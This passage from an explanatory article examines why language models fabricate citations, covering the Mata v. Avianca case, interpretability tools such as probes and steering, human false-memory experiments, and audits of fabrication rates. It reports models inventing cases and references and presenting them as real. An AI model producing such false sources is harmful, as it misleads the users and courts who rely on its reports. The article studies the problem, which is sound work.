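# Fabricated citations as reconstructive memory, and whether a model's internals reveal them

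## What a fabricated citation is, and how researchers look inside a language model

A fabricated citation is a reference to an article, court case or other work that does not exist. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce one when a user asks for sources, with a title that fits the topic and a correct format. How often this happens varies widely with the model and the request. Fabricated citations have appeared in court filings and the bibliographies of published papers. Research in two fields is relevant to why this happens. Psychologists have long studied a similar-looking error in people, who can remember words and events they never encountered, and computer scientists have developed ways to examine the numbers a model computes as it writes.

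### One reference, field by field

In 2023, lawyers in a suit against the airline Avianca in a federal court in New York cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which one of them had got from ChatGPT. A reader can check each field of a reference separately. The fields here are the names of the parties, the volume and page of the Federal Reporter (a printed series of court decisions), the court and the year. An academic reference has a title, authors, a venue (the journal or conference), a year and often a DOI, which is the work's permanent identifier.

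The judge's findings in *Mata v. Avianca* show that the fabricated case was a new combination of parts, nearly all of which were real or had the form of something real. The Eleventh Circuit is a real appeals court, but no party called Varghese had appeared there since its electronic filing began in 2010. Volume 925 is also real and contains decisions from 2019, but the citation leads to a different case from a different court, *J.D. v. Azar*. When the judge demanded the full decision, the lawyers submitted text from ChatGPT. Its docket number belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and its panel consisted of three real judges, one of them from another circuit.

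That is a work that does not exist. The invented decision itself cited other decisions, and some of those citations fail differently. *In re PPI Enterprises* is a real case with the right volume and page, but the text assigns it to the Second Circuit when the Third Circuit decided it: a real work with one wrong detail. *Begier v. I.R.S.* has every field right, yet the decision never discusses the bankruptcy rule that it supposedly supports. (Neither does *PPI Enterprises*, so one citation can contain two errors.)

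The remaining error is citing a real work with the wrong author. A reference that gives a real work the wrong author, venue or year is a misattributed citation, as opposed to a fabricated one. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined false references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One reference names MuSR, a real paper on testing the reasoning of language models, but omits two of its authors and adds Kyle Richardson, who did not write it. A model makes the same error when it credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper that other people wrote.

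It is not always clear whether a false citation is a real work with wrong details or an invented one. ChatGPT's text also cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision. The Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, so the citation could be counted as a real work with the wrong court, year and page, or as an invented work with a borrowed name. The judge said only that it "does not exist as cited". Anyone who counts false references has to make such choices. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) give each kind of wrong field its own code and keep a separate class for cases that public records cannot settle, such as an author's nickname. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) classify the ways a real source can fail to support a claim. They distinguish between sources with no relevant evidence, sources that support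 only part of the sentence, and over-generalization, as when a finding about Twitter is cited as a finding about all social media.

These distinctions matter for the comparison with memory because a model that attaches the wrong author to a real title must have retained something of the title, whereas a model can invent a case if it has only learned well how case citations look.

### Writing from memory and copying from a source

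ChatGPT did not look up the case, although the lawyer who used it testified that he had assumed it "is finding that case somewhere". A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, fixed by training. The model takes the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

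Suppose the text has reached "China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F." Legal writing continues from there in only a few common ways, such as "2d" and "3d", for the second and third series of the Federal Reporter, so a well-trained model gives such tokens most of the probability. Say the software picks "3d". A year comes later, after "(11th Cir.", and a model could learn that third-series volumes numbered around 925 date from 2019 without having retained a single case. The model has much less evidence for the page number. Every run still produces a token, so a number with no case behind it can enter the text just as a correct one would. That number then becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

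This loop includes no catalogue lookup. The same procedure produces correct and fabricated references, and a reference is correct only if training left the weights in a state that reproduces that particular string. Parametric memory is what a model can produce from its weights alone. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, isolate it by giving models a research topic and asking for title, authors, venue, year and DOI, with no search tool.

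Many assistants can now query a search engine or a library database, and the software pastes the result into the model's input, so the model only has to copy the citation rather than recall it. The tool described in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) removes the copying step too, by fetching the finished record from a bibliographic server. With either method, a writer can still cite a real paper for a result it doesn't report, and a search can return the wrong paper. But both methods largely remove the need for recall, and recall is what makes the comparison with human memory interesting.

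### What there is to look at

**Hidden states and layers.** A model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ, for a standard design, as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

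Each layer adds to a token's hidden state instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can survive to the last, where the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so at "Michael" the model can't tell Michael Jordan from Michael Jackson. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) therefore takes its measurements at the last token of a name.

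Information moves between tokens only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head divides a total weight of one among that token and the earlier ones, then adds the weighted mixture of their contents to the token's hidden state. The standard example is copying, such as continuing the sequence A B C A B with C. One head adds to each token a trace of the token before it, so C now contains a trace of B. At the second B, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the token with that trace and raises the probability of C. A model can use this kind of mechanism to reproduce a retrieved reference in its input.

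The other half of a layer consists of **feed-forward neurons**, which work on each token separately. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the hidden state by its own weights and adds up the results. In the simplest design, it outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. With weights 2 and −1, a hidden state of (3, 1) gives 5 and (1, 4) gives 0. The output determines how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern back into the hidden state. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the open model whose internals Chen and colleagues examine, has 64 layers with 27,648 of these neurons in each, or about 1.77 million in total.

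**Features and sparse autoencoders.** It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing. Many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features: directions in the space of hidden states that correspond to a recognisable property, such as "this is a year". A space can contain more useful directions than it has dimensions. Take a hidden state of only two numbers, (1.4, 1.4), and three candidate features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). One can write the state as 1.4 of the first plus 1.4 of the second, or more economically as 2 of the third alone. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to find such economical descriptions. Its training minimises

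‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the reconstructed hidden state, z is the list of feature strengths, and λ sets the price of using them. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards leaving most features at zero. The network supplies no names for what it finds. A person, or another model, looks at the passages where a feature is active and proposes a label, which may be wrong.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. The researcher collects hidden states for many references already labelled true or false, and fits one weight for each number in the hidden state. The probe's score is the weighted sum of those numbers. If the fitted weights are 3 and −1, a hidden state of (0.6, 0.4) scores 1.4 and one of (0.1, 0.9) scores −0.6; a positive score might mean "false reference". The probe is separate from the model and doesn't change it, and the researcher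 chooses which property to predict.

In **steering**, the researcher changes the model's computation. A common method is to take the average hidden state over prompts where the model declines to answer and subtract the average over prompts where it answers, which gives a direction v. During a new run, the researcher replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the model now declines questions it would otherwise answer, v influences declining. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may disturb several features at once, and that a direction found on one set of prompts may fail on another.

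**Activation patching** means copying a hidden state, or the output of a single component, from one run into another. For example, a researcher gives a model "The author of *Dracula* is" and saves the hidden state at the end of the title in, say, layer 15. The researcher then runs "The author of *Emma* is" and puts the saved state in the same place. If the answer changes from Jane Austen to Bram Stoker, the saved state contained enough information to determine the author. Researchers usually measure how much the swap changes the original answer's score relative to the other answer's. They can map where the information is by repeating the swap at other layers and tokens. A swap that changes nothing is weaker evidence, because the model may have the same information elsewhere.

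### How to score a detector, and what a good score means

Studies of probes mostly report their success as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives a simpler reading, in which AUROC is the probability that a random item from the class that should score higher outscores a random item from the other class. Suppose a detector gives higher scores to references that are more likely to be false by its estimate. In a toy set, the five true references score 0.75, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The five false ones compare with them as follows.

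| Score of the false reference | True references it outscores |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 2 |

That makes 20 wins in 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.80. A tie would count as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC measures how well the detector ranks false references above true ones, but it doesn't determine which threshold to use. With a threshold of 0.55, this detector catches four of the five false references and wrongly flags one true one. At 0.25, it catches all five and wrongly flags three. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common false references are, but the share of flags that are mistaken does. In a bibliography of 1,000 entries, 10 of them false, a detector with the same error rates as at the 0.55 threshold would flag 8 of the false entries and 198 of the 990 true ones, so about 96% of its flags would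 be mistaken.

A probe with a high AUROC is evidence that hidden states contain information about whether a reference is false, but not that the model uses that information when it writes. This is a second, less obvious limit, and Barez and colleagues give two main reasons for it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. Or the probe may be detecting something that is merely correlated with falsehood. For example, if the false references in a test set happen to have longer titles, a probe sensitive to length will do well without detecting whether a reference is false.

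Finding out whether the model uses the information takes an intervention. One can steer along the probe's direction w, or remove that direction from the hidden state,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and see whether the output changes. A change suggests that the model was using what the probe found, provided the removal did no other damage. No change leaves the matter open, again because of possible duplicates. For someone who only wants a warning light, none of this is fatal, since a detector can be useful without its signal playing any part in the model's choice of words. It does matter for anyone who wants to conclude that a model somehow "knew" the reference was false.

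### Two separate questions

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) raise that idea in the title of their paper, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They investigate it by asking the model further questions about a reference it has just given, without examining its hidden states. Researchers use probes and patching to study the same question through those states.

Whether the errors resemble human false memories is a separate question from whether a model's hidden states reveal them. A model might assemble references from the general meaning of its training data, much as people reconstruct events from gist, and its hidden states might or might not differ sharply between invented and remembered works. A probe could also detect every false reference in a model whose mistakes have no human counterpart. Researchers can test the resemblance by giving people and models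 comparable tasks and checking whether they fail on the same items. Testing detection requires references already checked against the record and access to the hidden states behind them.

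## False-memory experiments on people, and the same tests given to models

*How gist and association affect false memory* (2025) defines a false memory as the recognition or recall of something that a person never experienced or experienced differently. In most false-memory experiments, the experimenter chooses the material that people study and can therefore check every later answer against it. The materials range from folk tales to nonsense words, and several of the resulting errors may have a counterpart in false citations.

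### Retold stories and missing words

The English psychologist Frederic Bartlett gave students a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and asked them to retell it after various intervals. In the versions he printed in *Remembering* (1932), the tale shifts toward what an English student would expect, with canoes becoming boats, for example. Bartlett argued that people rebuild a complex event from stored pieces and general knowledge each time they recall it. He gave examples rather than error rates, but Bergman and Roediger later repeated the experiment and scored each recalled statement. Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, replot their data, in which the share of recalled statements with major distortions grows with the delay.

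Word lists allow a more controlled test. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived a task that James Deese had devised in 1959, and psychologists now call it the DRM task after the three of them. Each list consists of words that people associate with a word the list leaves out, called the critical lure. For the lure *sleep*, the list includes *bed*, *rest*, *tired* and *dream*. Participants study the lists and then either recall as many words as they can or judge whether each test word was on a list.

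People report the lure very often, and they are highly confident in these false memories. In a 2017 version of the experiment by Pardilla-Delgado and Payne, participants accepted 70% of the lures. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) later gave the same lists to language models in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* (2026) reports that in some conditions people accept lures as often as words they studied. Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021) report in *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* that four or five related words are enough to produce the effect, that it can last for weeks or months, and that warning people about the lure reduces it without removing it.

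### Parts of two memories joined together

A DRM lure is a complete word that the participant already knew. In *Memory-conjunction errors*, Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran (1992) examined a different error, in which people combine parts of two things they studied into one they did not study.

Each of 48 students memorised 24 two-syllable nonsense words. Suppose two of them were *zibtav* and *nukmep*. The later test mixed studied words with two kinds of new word. A conjunction word, such as *zibmep*, combined syllables from two studied words. A feature word, such as *zibruf*, joined a studied syllable to a new one. The students accepted 93% of the studied words and 33% of the conjunction words, and they made slightly more than three times as many conjunction errors as feature errors. The experimenters then warned another 24 students that some test words would recombine old syllables. These students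 accepted only 19% of the conjunction words, but they also accepted fewer of the studied words (84%), and they still made about three times as many conjunction errors as feature errors. The warning made people more cautious but not much better at telling which syllables belonged together.

In recognition tests, people may only be reacting to how familiar the parts look, so Reinitz and colleagues also tested recall, using 18 sentences such as "The lawyer saw the bear". Twenty-four students wrote down the sentences they remembered and got about nine right on average. When they wrote a wrong sentence with two nouns, both were nearly always nouns they had studied. Thirteen students joined nouns from two different sentences at least once, while the whole experiment produced only three cases of a studied noun joined to one that had never appeared.

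### Familiarity mistaken for knowledge

A name can feel familiar because its bearer is famous or because one read it ten minutes ago. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, used this ambiguity to separate familiarity from recollection. Their 64 students read a list of names aloud, half of them famous and half not. The famous ones were people like Satchel Paige and Christopher Wren, chosen because many students would recognise the name without being able to say what the person did. The students then judged the fame of some of these names mixed with new ones. Those who had read the list with full attention answered "famous" at these rates:

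| | New names | Names read earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 49% | 66% |
| Nonfamous people | 13% | 25% |

Reading a nonfamous name once nearly doubled the chance that a student would later call it famous. It did not help students tell famous people from nonfamous ones. A standard measure of discrimination is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where H is the rate of correct "famous" answers, F is the rate of mistaken ones, and Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The averages in the table give a d′ of 1.10 for new names and 1.09 for names read earlier. The students had become more willing to answer "famous" and no better at knowing who was.

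Half of the students had listened for runs of odd digits while they read the names. They later recognised only 43% of the names they had read, against 65% for the other students, but they called the nonfamous ones famous just as often. Dividing their attention had impaired recollection but not familiarity. In two further experiments, all the names on the first list were nonfamous and the students knew it, so anyone who recollected reading a name could be certain it was not famous. Dividing attention again reduced recognition of the list but not the gain in familiarity.

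Jacoby and other colleagues also ran a version with a day's delay, which gave rise to the phrase about becoming famous overnight. Banaji adapted that version, with delays of 24 or 48 hours, and found that people needed less evidence to call a familiar name famous if it was a man's. How people interpret familiarity therefore depends partly on their expectations.

Reder and Ritter (1992) showed that familiarity can influence whether people try to answer from memory. Participants saw arithmetic problems and had to decide very quickly whether to retrieve the answer or calculate it. Some problems came up repeatedly. The experimenters then kept the numbers of a practised problem but changed the operation, so the participants had never worked out the answer. They still tended to choose retrieval. Their feeling of knowing depended on whether the terms of the question were familiar, not on whether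 they had the answer.

Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith (1996) examined what happens when people may decline to answer. They separated monitoring, which is judging how likely a candidate answer is to be right, from control, which is deciding whether to give it. In a hypothetical test, someone who must answer all 100 questions gets 50 right. When allowed to decline, they skip 40 questions, including 10 they would have got right. Their accuracy rises from 50% to 67% (40 of 60), but they give 10 fewer correct answers. If their monitoring were no better than chance, they would skip 40 questions at random, lose 20 correct answers, and still be right only half the time. Declining improves accuracy only if people's sense of knowing matches what they know, and in Reder and Ritter's result it did not.

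### Two theories of false memory

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store two traces of an experience at once, a verbatim trace of its exact form and a gist trace of its meaning. Someone who studies *bed*, *rest* and *tired* stores a verbatim trace of each word and a gist trace something like "words about sleeping". Verbatim traces become inaccessible sooner than gist traces. At the test, *bed* tends to bring back its own verbatim trace. *Sleep* has no verbatim trace, but it feels familiar because it matches the gist very well. A person who can still retrieve the studied words may notice that *sleep* was not among them and reject it, while a person who has only the gist left accepts it.

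Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay (1993) emphasize a later step, when people judge where a memory came from. In their source-monitoring account, memories carry no reliable label of their source, so people infer it from a memory's qualities, such as the amount of visual detail and any traces of their own thinking, and from whether the source is plausible. A participant may well think of *sleep* while studying the list. Later the word comes to mind easily, and the participant has to decide whether they read it or only thought of it. They make the error when they attribute their own thought to the list.

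Fuzzy-trace theory attributes the mistake mainly to what remains in memory, whereas the source-monitoring account attributes it to how a person interprets what memory supplies. Warnings reduce the DRM effect, which suggests that a stricter decision helps, but much of the effect remains, so the warning experiments don't settle the matter. Fuzzy-trace theory more easily explains why young children make fewer DRM errors than adults in some studies, since they are worse at extracting the gist of a list. The source-monitoring account more easily explains why people can remember a fact correctly but misremember who told them. Many researchers combine parts of both. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, for instance, attributes DRM errors both to activation that spreads from the studied words to the lure and to a failure to monitor what comes to mind.

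Brain scans provide some evidence that overlap in meaning matters. Scientific American's *What Happens in the Brain When We Misremember* describes a study in which Martin Chadwick and colleagues scanned 18 people as they saw short lists and their lures. In one region, the temporal pole, the more closely the response to a lure resembled the average response to its list, the more often that list had produced false memories in an earlier study. People also correctly recalled more words from the lists that most resembled their lures. The organisation by meaning that led to the errors also seems to have helped true recall.

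In *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, Spens and Burgess (2024) built a computer model of human memory as reconstruction. One network, representing the hippocampus, stores each event after a single exposure. It then replays its memories to train a second network, a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them. Because those numbers can't hold every detail, the second network learns what such inputs usually look like and fills in the rest. The handwritten digits it reconstructed were more alike, and closer to a typical digit, than the originals.

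For the DRM task, they trained the autoencoder on simple stories reduced to word counts, so that it learned which words occur together. They stored each DRM list as a unique tag plus the autoencoder's compressed summary, then used the tag to retrieve the list. A summary that regenerates *bed* and *dream* tends to regenerate *sleep* too. The simulated memory often produced the lure, left out some of the real words and added a few other related ones. Longer lists made the lure more likely, as they do in people. (*Optimal forgetting* (2020) takes a similar approach with an autoencoder trained on excerpts from Wikipedia.) The simulation has no step for judging where a word came from, so compression is enough to produce these errors, though this doesn't show that human errors arise the same way.

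In the model, the hippocampal network separately stores only the parts of an event that the autoencoder predicts badly. For a forest scene, it would store little about the trees but much more about a strange animal among them. When Spens and Burgess raised the threshold for what counted as surprising, the system stored less, and its recall became more typical and less accurate.

### Confabulation as a name for what models do

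Neurologists use "confabulation" for false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive. In 1987 Michael Kopelman compared patients with Alzheimer's disease to those with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows long-term alcohol abuse. He distinguished spontaneous confabulation, which is confident, elaborate and internally coherent, from provoked confabulation, which consists of briefer wrong answers to direct questions.

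Computer scientists mostly call a model's false statements "hallucinations". Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, object that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model isn't perceiving anything when it writes a false sentence. Following a 2023 article by Smith, Greaves and Panch, they prefer "confabulation" as the general term, because it concerns memory and implies no deceit.

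The replacement also has problems. Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, write that confabulation typically happens when mechanisms for controlling and validating memory fail, and that current language models operate without such mechanisms. If so, nothing has failed when a model fabricates a reference, and the clinical comparison loses its main point. Whether models lack such mechanisms is an empirical question that depends on what researchers find in their hidden states. A related objection is that confabulation in a patient is a departure from normal remembering, whereas a model produces correct and false references by the same next-token procedure. It is also difficult to define confabulation in a model without implying intention. Berberette and colleagues stress that models lack awareness, but their own definition includes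 an "intention of accurately fulfilling the user's prompt".

They also apply the term "source amnesia", the loss of where one learned something, to a citation made up by LLaMA-2 7B. They asked the model to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then to cite a source for its description. It named and summarised a paper that does not exist. The term fits this case rather badly, because a person with source amnesia once had a source and has lost track of it. The model's description probably drew on many texts at once, in which case there was no single source to forget. A person who had no single source to recall would also more often say "I read it somewhere" than invent a paper.

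"Confabulation" is more useful as a description of behaviour, and *The Character of Confabulation* (2026) measures it in 200 answers to trivia questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before answering. The study replaces Kopelman's clinical criteria with three quantities: how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, how much elaboration it adds, and the gap between its stated and actual confidence. The resulting labels agreed substantially with 50 assigned by hand (κ = 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). With reasoning off, the model declined 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted all of them, got 17% right and confabulated on 66% (29% classed as spontaneous and 37% as provoked).

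Reasoning raised accuracy in Koriat and Goldsmith's sense, the share of attempted answers that are correct, from about 10% to 17%, but it increased the tendency to answer much more. The labels "provoked" and "spontaneous" confabulation are hard to apply to citations. A request for references is a direct question, which is how clinicians elicit provoked confabulation, but the reply often has the detail and coherence of spontaneous confabulation.

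### Five predictions for citations

If false citations resemble human false memories, the experiments suggest what they should look like.

1. **Errors fit the topic.** People falsely remember *sleep* after a list about sleeping, and much less often an unrelated word. A fabricated title should therefore suit the request, and a wrong author should usually be someone from the right field. This prediction is easy to satisfy. Any program that continues text plausibly will stay on topic, whether or not it resembles human memory.

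2. **Exact details fail more often than meaningful ones.** Gist can supply a sensible title or a likely journal, but no amount of gist yields a page number or a DOI. A fair test has to allow for lucky guesses. A model that knows only that a paper is from the last ten years will get the year right about one time in ten, and will practically never guess a DOI.

3. **Models recall often-seen works exactly.** Repetition strengthens memory for exact wording, so a paper that appears in thousands of bibliographies should come back with every field correct. For works that the model met only a few times in training, something of the meaning may survive without the details. One would expect many misattributed citations there, and more outright fabrication on topics where the model has retained hardly any real works.

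4. **Models recombine parts of real references.** Reinitz and colleagues' students joined two studied nouns far more often than a studied noun and a new one. Likewise, false citations should more often join a real author to another person's real title than to an invented title. Researchers need a baseline for chance here too, since an invented "J. Smith" will match a real author in almost any field.

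5. **A familiar name raises willingness to answer without raising knowledge.** Suppose one asks for a paper by a famous economist on a subject she never wrote about, and makes the same request for an obscure economist. The model should produce a reference more often for the famous one, although no correct answer exists in either case. The choice of subject matters. On her usual subjects the model may really know her papers, and then willingness and knowledge would rise together.

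The fourth and fifth predictions are more informative than the others because a model could write plausible text without fulfilling them. It could invent new authors and titles each time and still stay on topic, and it could decline requests about famous and obscure people equally often.

### The DRM task given to models

De Langis and colleagues gave the DRM task to six open models. They put 12 word lists in the opening message, and each of 168 further messages asked whether a given word had been on any of them. They repeated the test with 30 variations of the prompt because small changes in wording can alter a model's score. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, used eight lists totaling 120 words and mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table gives the share of unseen words that each model wrongly accepted. The last row is from Cao and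 colleagues, and the others are from de Langis and colleagues.

| Model | Unrelated or other unseen words | Critical lures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3% | 11.4% |

De Langis and colleagues conclude that larger models are not susceptible to the illusion, while Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's errors as highly consistent with those of people. Their results differ less than their conclusions do. GPT-4.1 accepted lures about twice as often as other unseen words, but its rate is far below the 70% that Pardilla-Delgado and Payne found in people. Eight lists also have only eight critical lures, so the difference depends on very few words. Gemma 2 9B fits the human pattern better, since it rejected every unrelated word and accepted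 a fifth of the lures. Qwen2 7B made more errors than any other model, but it accepted unrelated words as readily as lures, so gist does not explain its errors.

Model size does not fully explain the results either. Cao and colleagues found that two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every lure, while GPT-4.1, which outperformed them on the other tasks, did not. Differences in prompts may explain part of this. Across their five tasks, de Langis and colleagues found that when Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B differed by at least ten points under one prompt, there was a 0.16 probability that another prompt would reverse their ranking.

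### False pairs made of familiar parts

Cao and colleagues also tested the fan effect, in which a fact becomes harder to verify as its parts appear in more facts. This test is closer to the problem of a real author attached to the wrong paper. GPT-4.1 read 980 pairs, each linking a made-up object to a made-up location, and then judged 980 true pairs and 980 false ones. The false pairs recombined objects and locations it had seen separately. An item's fan, the number of facts that include it, ranged from 1 to 20. The researchers repeated the test five times with new materials.

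| | Fan 1 | Fan 20 |
|---|---|---|
| True pairs accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| False pairs accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% |

The model almost always recognised true pairs, but it also accepted more than half of the false ones when their parts were very familiar. In a 1983 study by Reder and Ross, people's false acceptances also rose, from 9% at fan 1 to 22% at fan 4, while their correct acceptances did not consistently fall.

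The pattern also helps to choose between explanations. ACT-R, a computational theory of human thought, gives the strength of the link from a cue *j* to a stored fact *i* as

S_ji = S − ln(fan_j),

where S is the maximum strength. Raising the fan from 1 to 20 takes about 3 off each link, so true pairs should lose support. Cao and colleagues measured support as the logarithm of the odds that the model gave to "old" over "new". For true pairs the average rose, from about 6.6 to 8.3. For false pairs it climbed from about −4.7, odds of roughly 110 to 1 against, to about zero, which is even odds.

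A global-matching account fits better. It treats an item's familiarity as the sum of its partial matches to everything in memory. At fan 1, a false pair partly matches two studied pairs, one through its object and one through its location. At fan 20, it partly matches 40. Prolific authors and large journals would have the highest fan in a bibliography, so the same mechanism would make a false pairing of the two seem especially familiar. That extends the fourth prediction, but Cao and colleagues did not test citations.

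GPT-4.1's rate of false acceptances rose with the length of its input as well as with fan. The model answered all the questions in one continuous session, so its input kept growing, and the rate rose from 12.7% early in the test to 64.9% at the end. The experimenters had mixed the fan levels in random order, so this increase cannot explain the effect of fan.

### Memory for the prompt and memory in the weights

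In both the DRM and the fan tests, the material stays in the model's input while the model answers, so attention can reach any word of it and induction heads can copy from it. A person in the same position would take the test with the list on the desk. Having the list is better than having a verbatim trace, so fuzzy-trace theory would predict few errors, and most of the larger models made few. Their resistance to DRM lures is therefore very weak evidence about citations, which a model without a search tool has to produce from its weights alone. GPT-4.1's errors with recombined pairs are more striking because the correct pairs were in its input.

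In their 2026 paper, Spens and Burgess distinguish "in context" from "in weights" memory, and they test the latter by training Mistral 7B on particular stories. They aimed to simulate how human memories change, using the language model to represent the neocortex, but the experiments also show what a model retains from training. In one short story, a woman named Jane oversleeps and arrives an hour late on her first day at a new job. Before training, the model attributed her lateness to a "traffic delay", a reasonable guess. After training, it answered that she had overslept, but when it retold the story, it added that she had struggled to find the office.

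That addition came at least partly from the training text. The researchers had trained the model on a version of the story rebuilt from a compressed summary, and Jane already got lost in that version. Training on further stories then eroded the model's memory of this one. Given the opening sentence, the model now wrote that Jane was saving up to buy a house.

They also returned to Bartlett's story, "The War of the Ghosts". This time they trained separate copies of Mistral 7B on 1,000 Wikipedia articles about politics, health, the universe, sport or nature, then trained each copy on the story's original text. Given the story's first few words, each copy continued with words typical of its background topic, and its retellings as a whole moved toward that topic. Since the story was the same every time, the differences must have come from the earlier training. This is good evidence that existing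 knowledge distorts what a model recalls from its weights, in roughly the way Bartlett proposed for his students. It supports the mechanism behind the first prediction, though they tested only one story and a fairly small model.

Paraphrasing does much less damage to a story than to a reference, and the experiment involved no authors or page numbers. It also didn't have people and models answer the same questions from long-term memory. Šardi and Repovš propose a study that would give people misleading or ambiguous cues, forcing them to check what comes to mind, and ask language models parallel questions. They expect models to confabulate more as the prompts become vaguer, but have published only the plan. The closest equivalent for citations would be to ask researchers to write out references in their own field from memory, give a model the same requests, and compare which parts of the references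 each gets wrong.

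## Audits of the references that models produce

In an audit, researchers ask a language model for references and then look for each one in bibliographic databases. In an early audit, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Later audits cover many more models and references, and some score each field of a reference separately, so researchers can use them to test the predictions about gist, exact detail, repetition and recombination.

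### How often models fabricate references now

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked models to supply it without web search. The models date from March 2023 to May 2026. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find. Another 12.0% named a real paper but gave no working identifier, and 30.9% named a real paper with a working DOI or PubMed number. In the rest, the models declined to answer.

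The five models released in 2026 fabricated references 35.3% of the time. Across all 26 models, the rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B. Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests; when it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever declined and fabricated 13.0% of the time.

A model that names a real paper may still get its details wrong:

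| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors right, among those | Every field right, among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Even the best of the 26 models, Opus 4.6, got a reference completely right only slightly more than half the time.

The rate for a single model depends heavily on the task. In Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), *GhostCite*, 13 models listed references in 40 fields of computer science, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with 14.2% invalid. In Topaz and colleagues' audit the same model named a real paper with a working identifier only 45.4% of the time. A model that may list any papers in a field can pick the ones it knows, whereas a gap in a particular passage leaves it much less choice. (In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference had itself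 been a fabrication that got into print, so these passages may also be harder than average.)

There is much less evidence on models with web search. Xu and colleagues turned search on for some of their runs and found no consistent effect. But they reached the models through a third-party service, and they warn that its search setting may not have activated the developers' own search tools. The result is therefore weak evidence about assistants that actually retrieve a record and copy it.

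### How an audit decides that a work does not exist

Auditors infer that a work doesn't exist when a search fails to find it. They usually search by title and accept a record whose title is similar enough. Topaz and colleagues searched four indexes, required a similarity of at least 0.90, and reviewed every candidate match by hand. A real paper that none of the indexes covers would count as fabricated.

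A detector's flags are more often wrong when false references are rare. Xu and colleagues checked 400 model-generated references that their software had flagged as invalid, and 98% were. They then ran the software on 2.2 million references in published papers, nearly all of them real, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants checked these by hand over about a month and found that 51.4% were real papers, 19.4% were websites and other non-academic sources, and 29.2% were invalid.

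Scoring rules can also misclassify references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, audited 69,557 references from ten models and gave each one up to 100 points:

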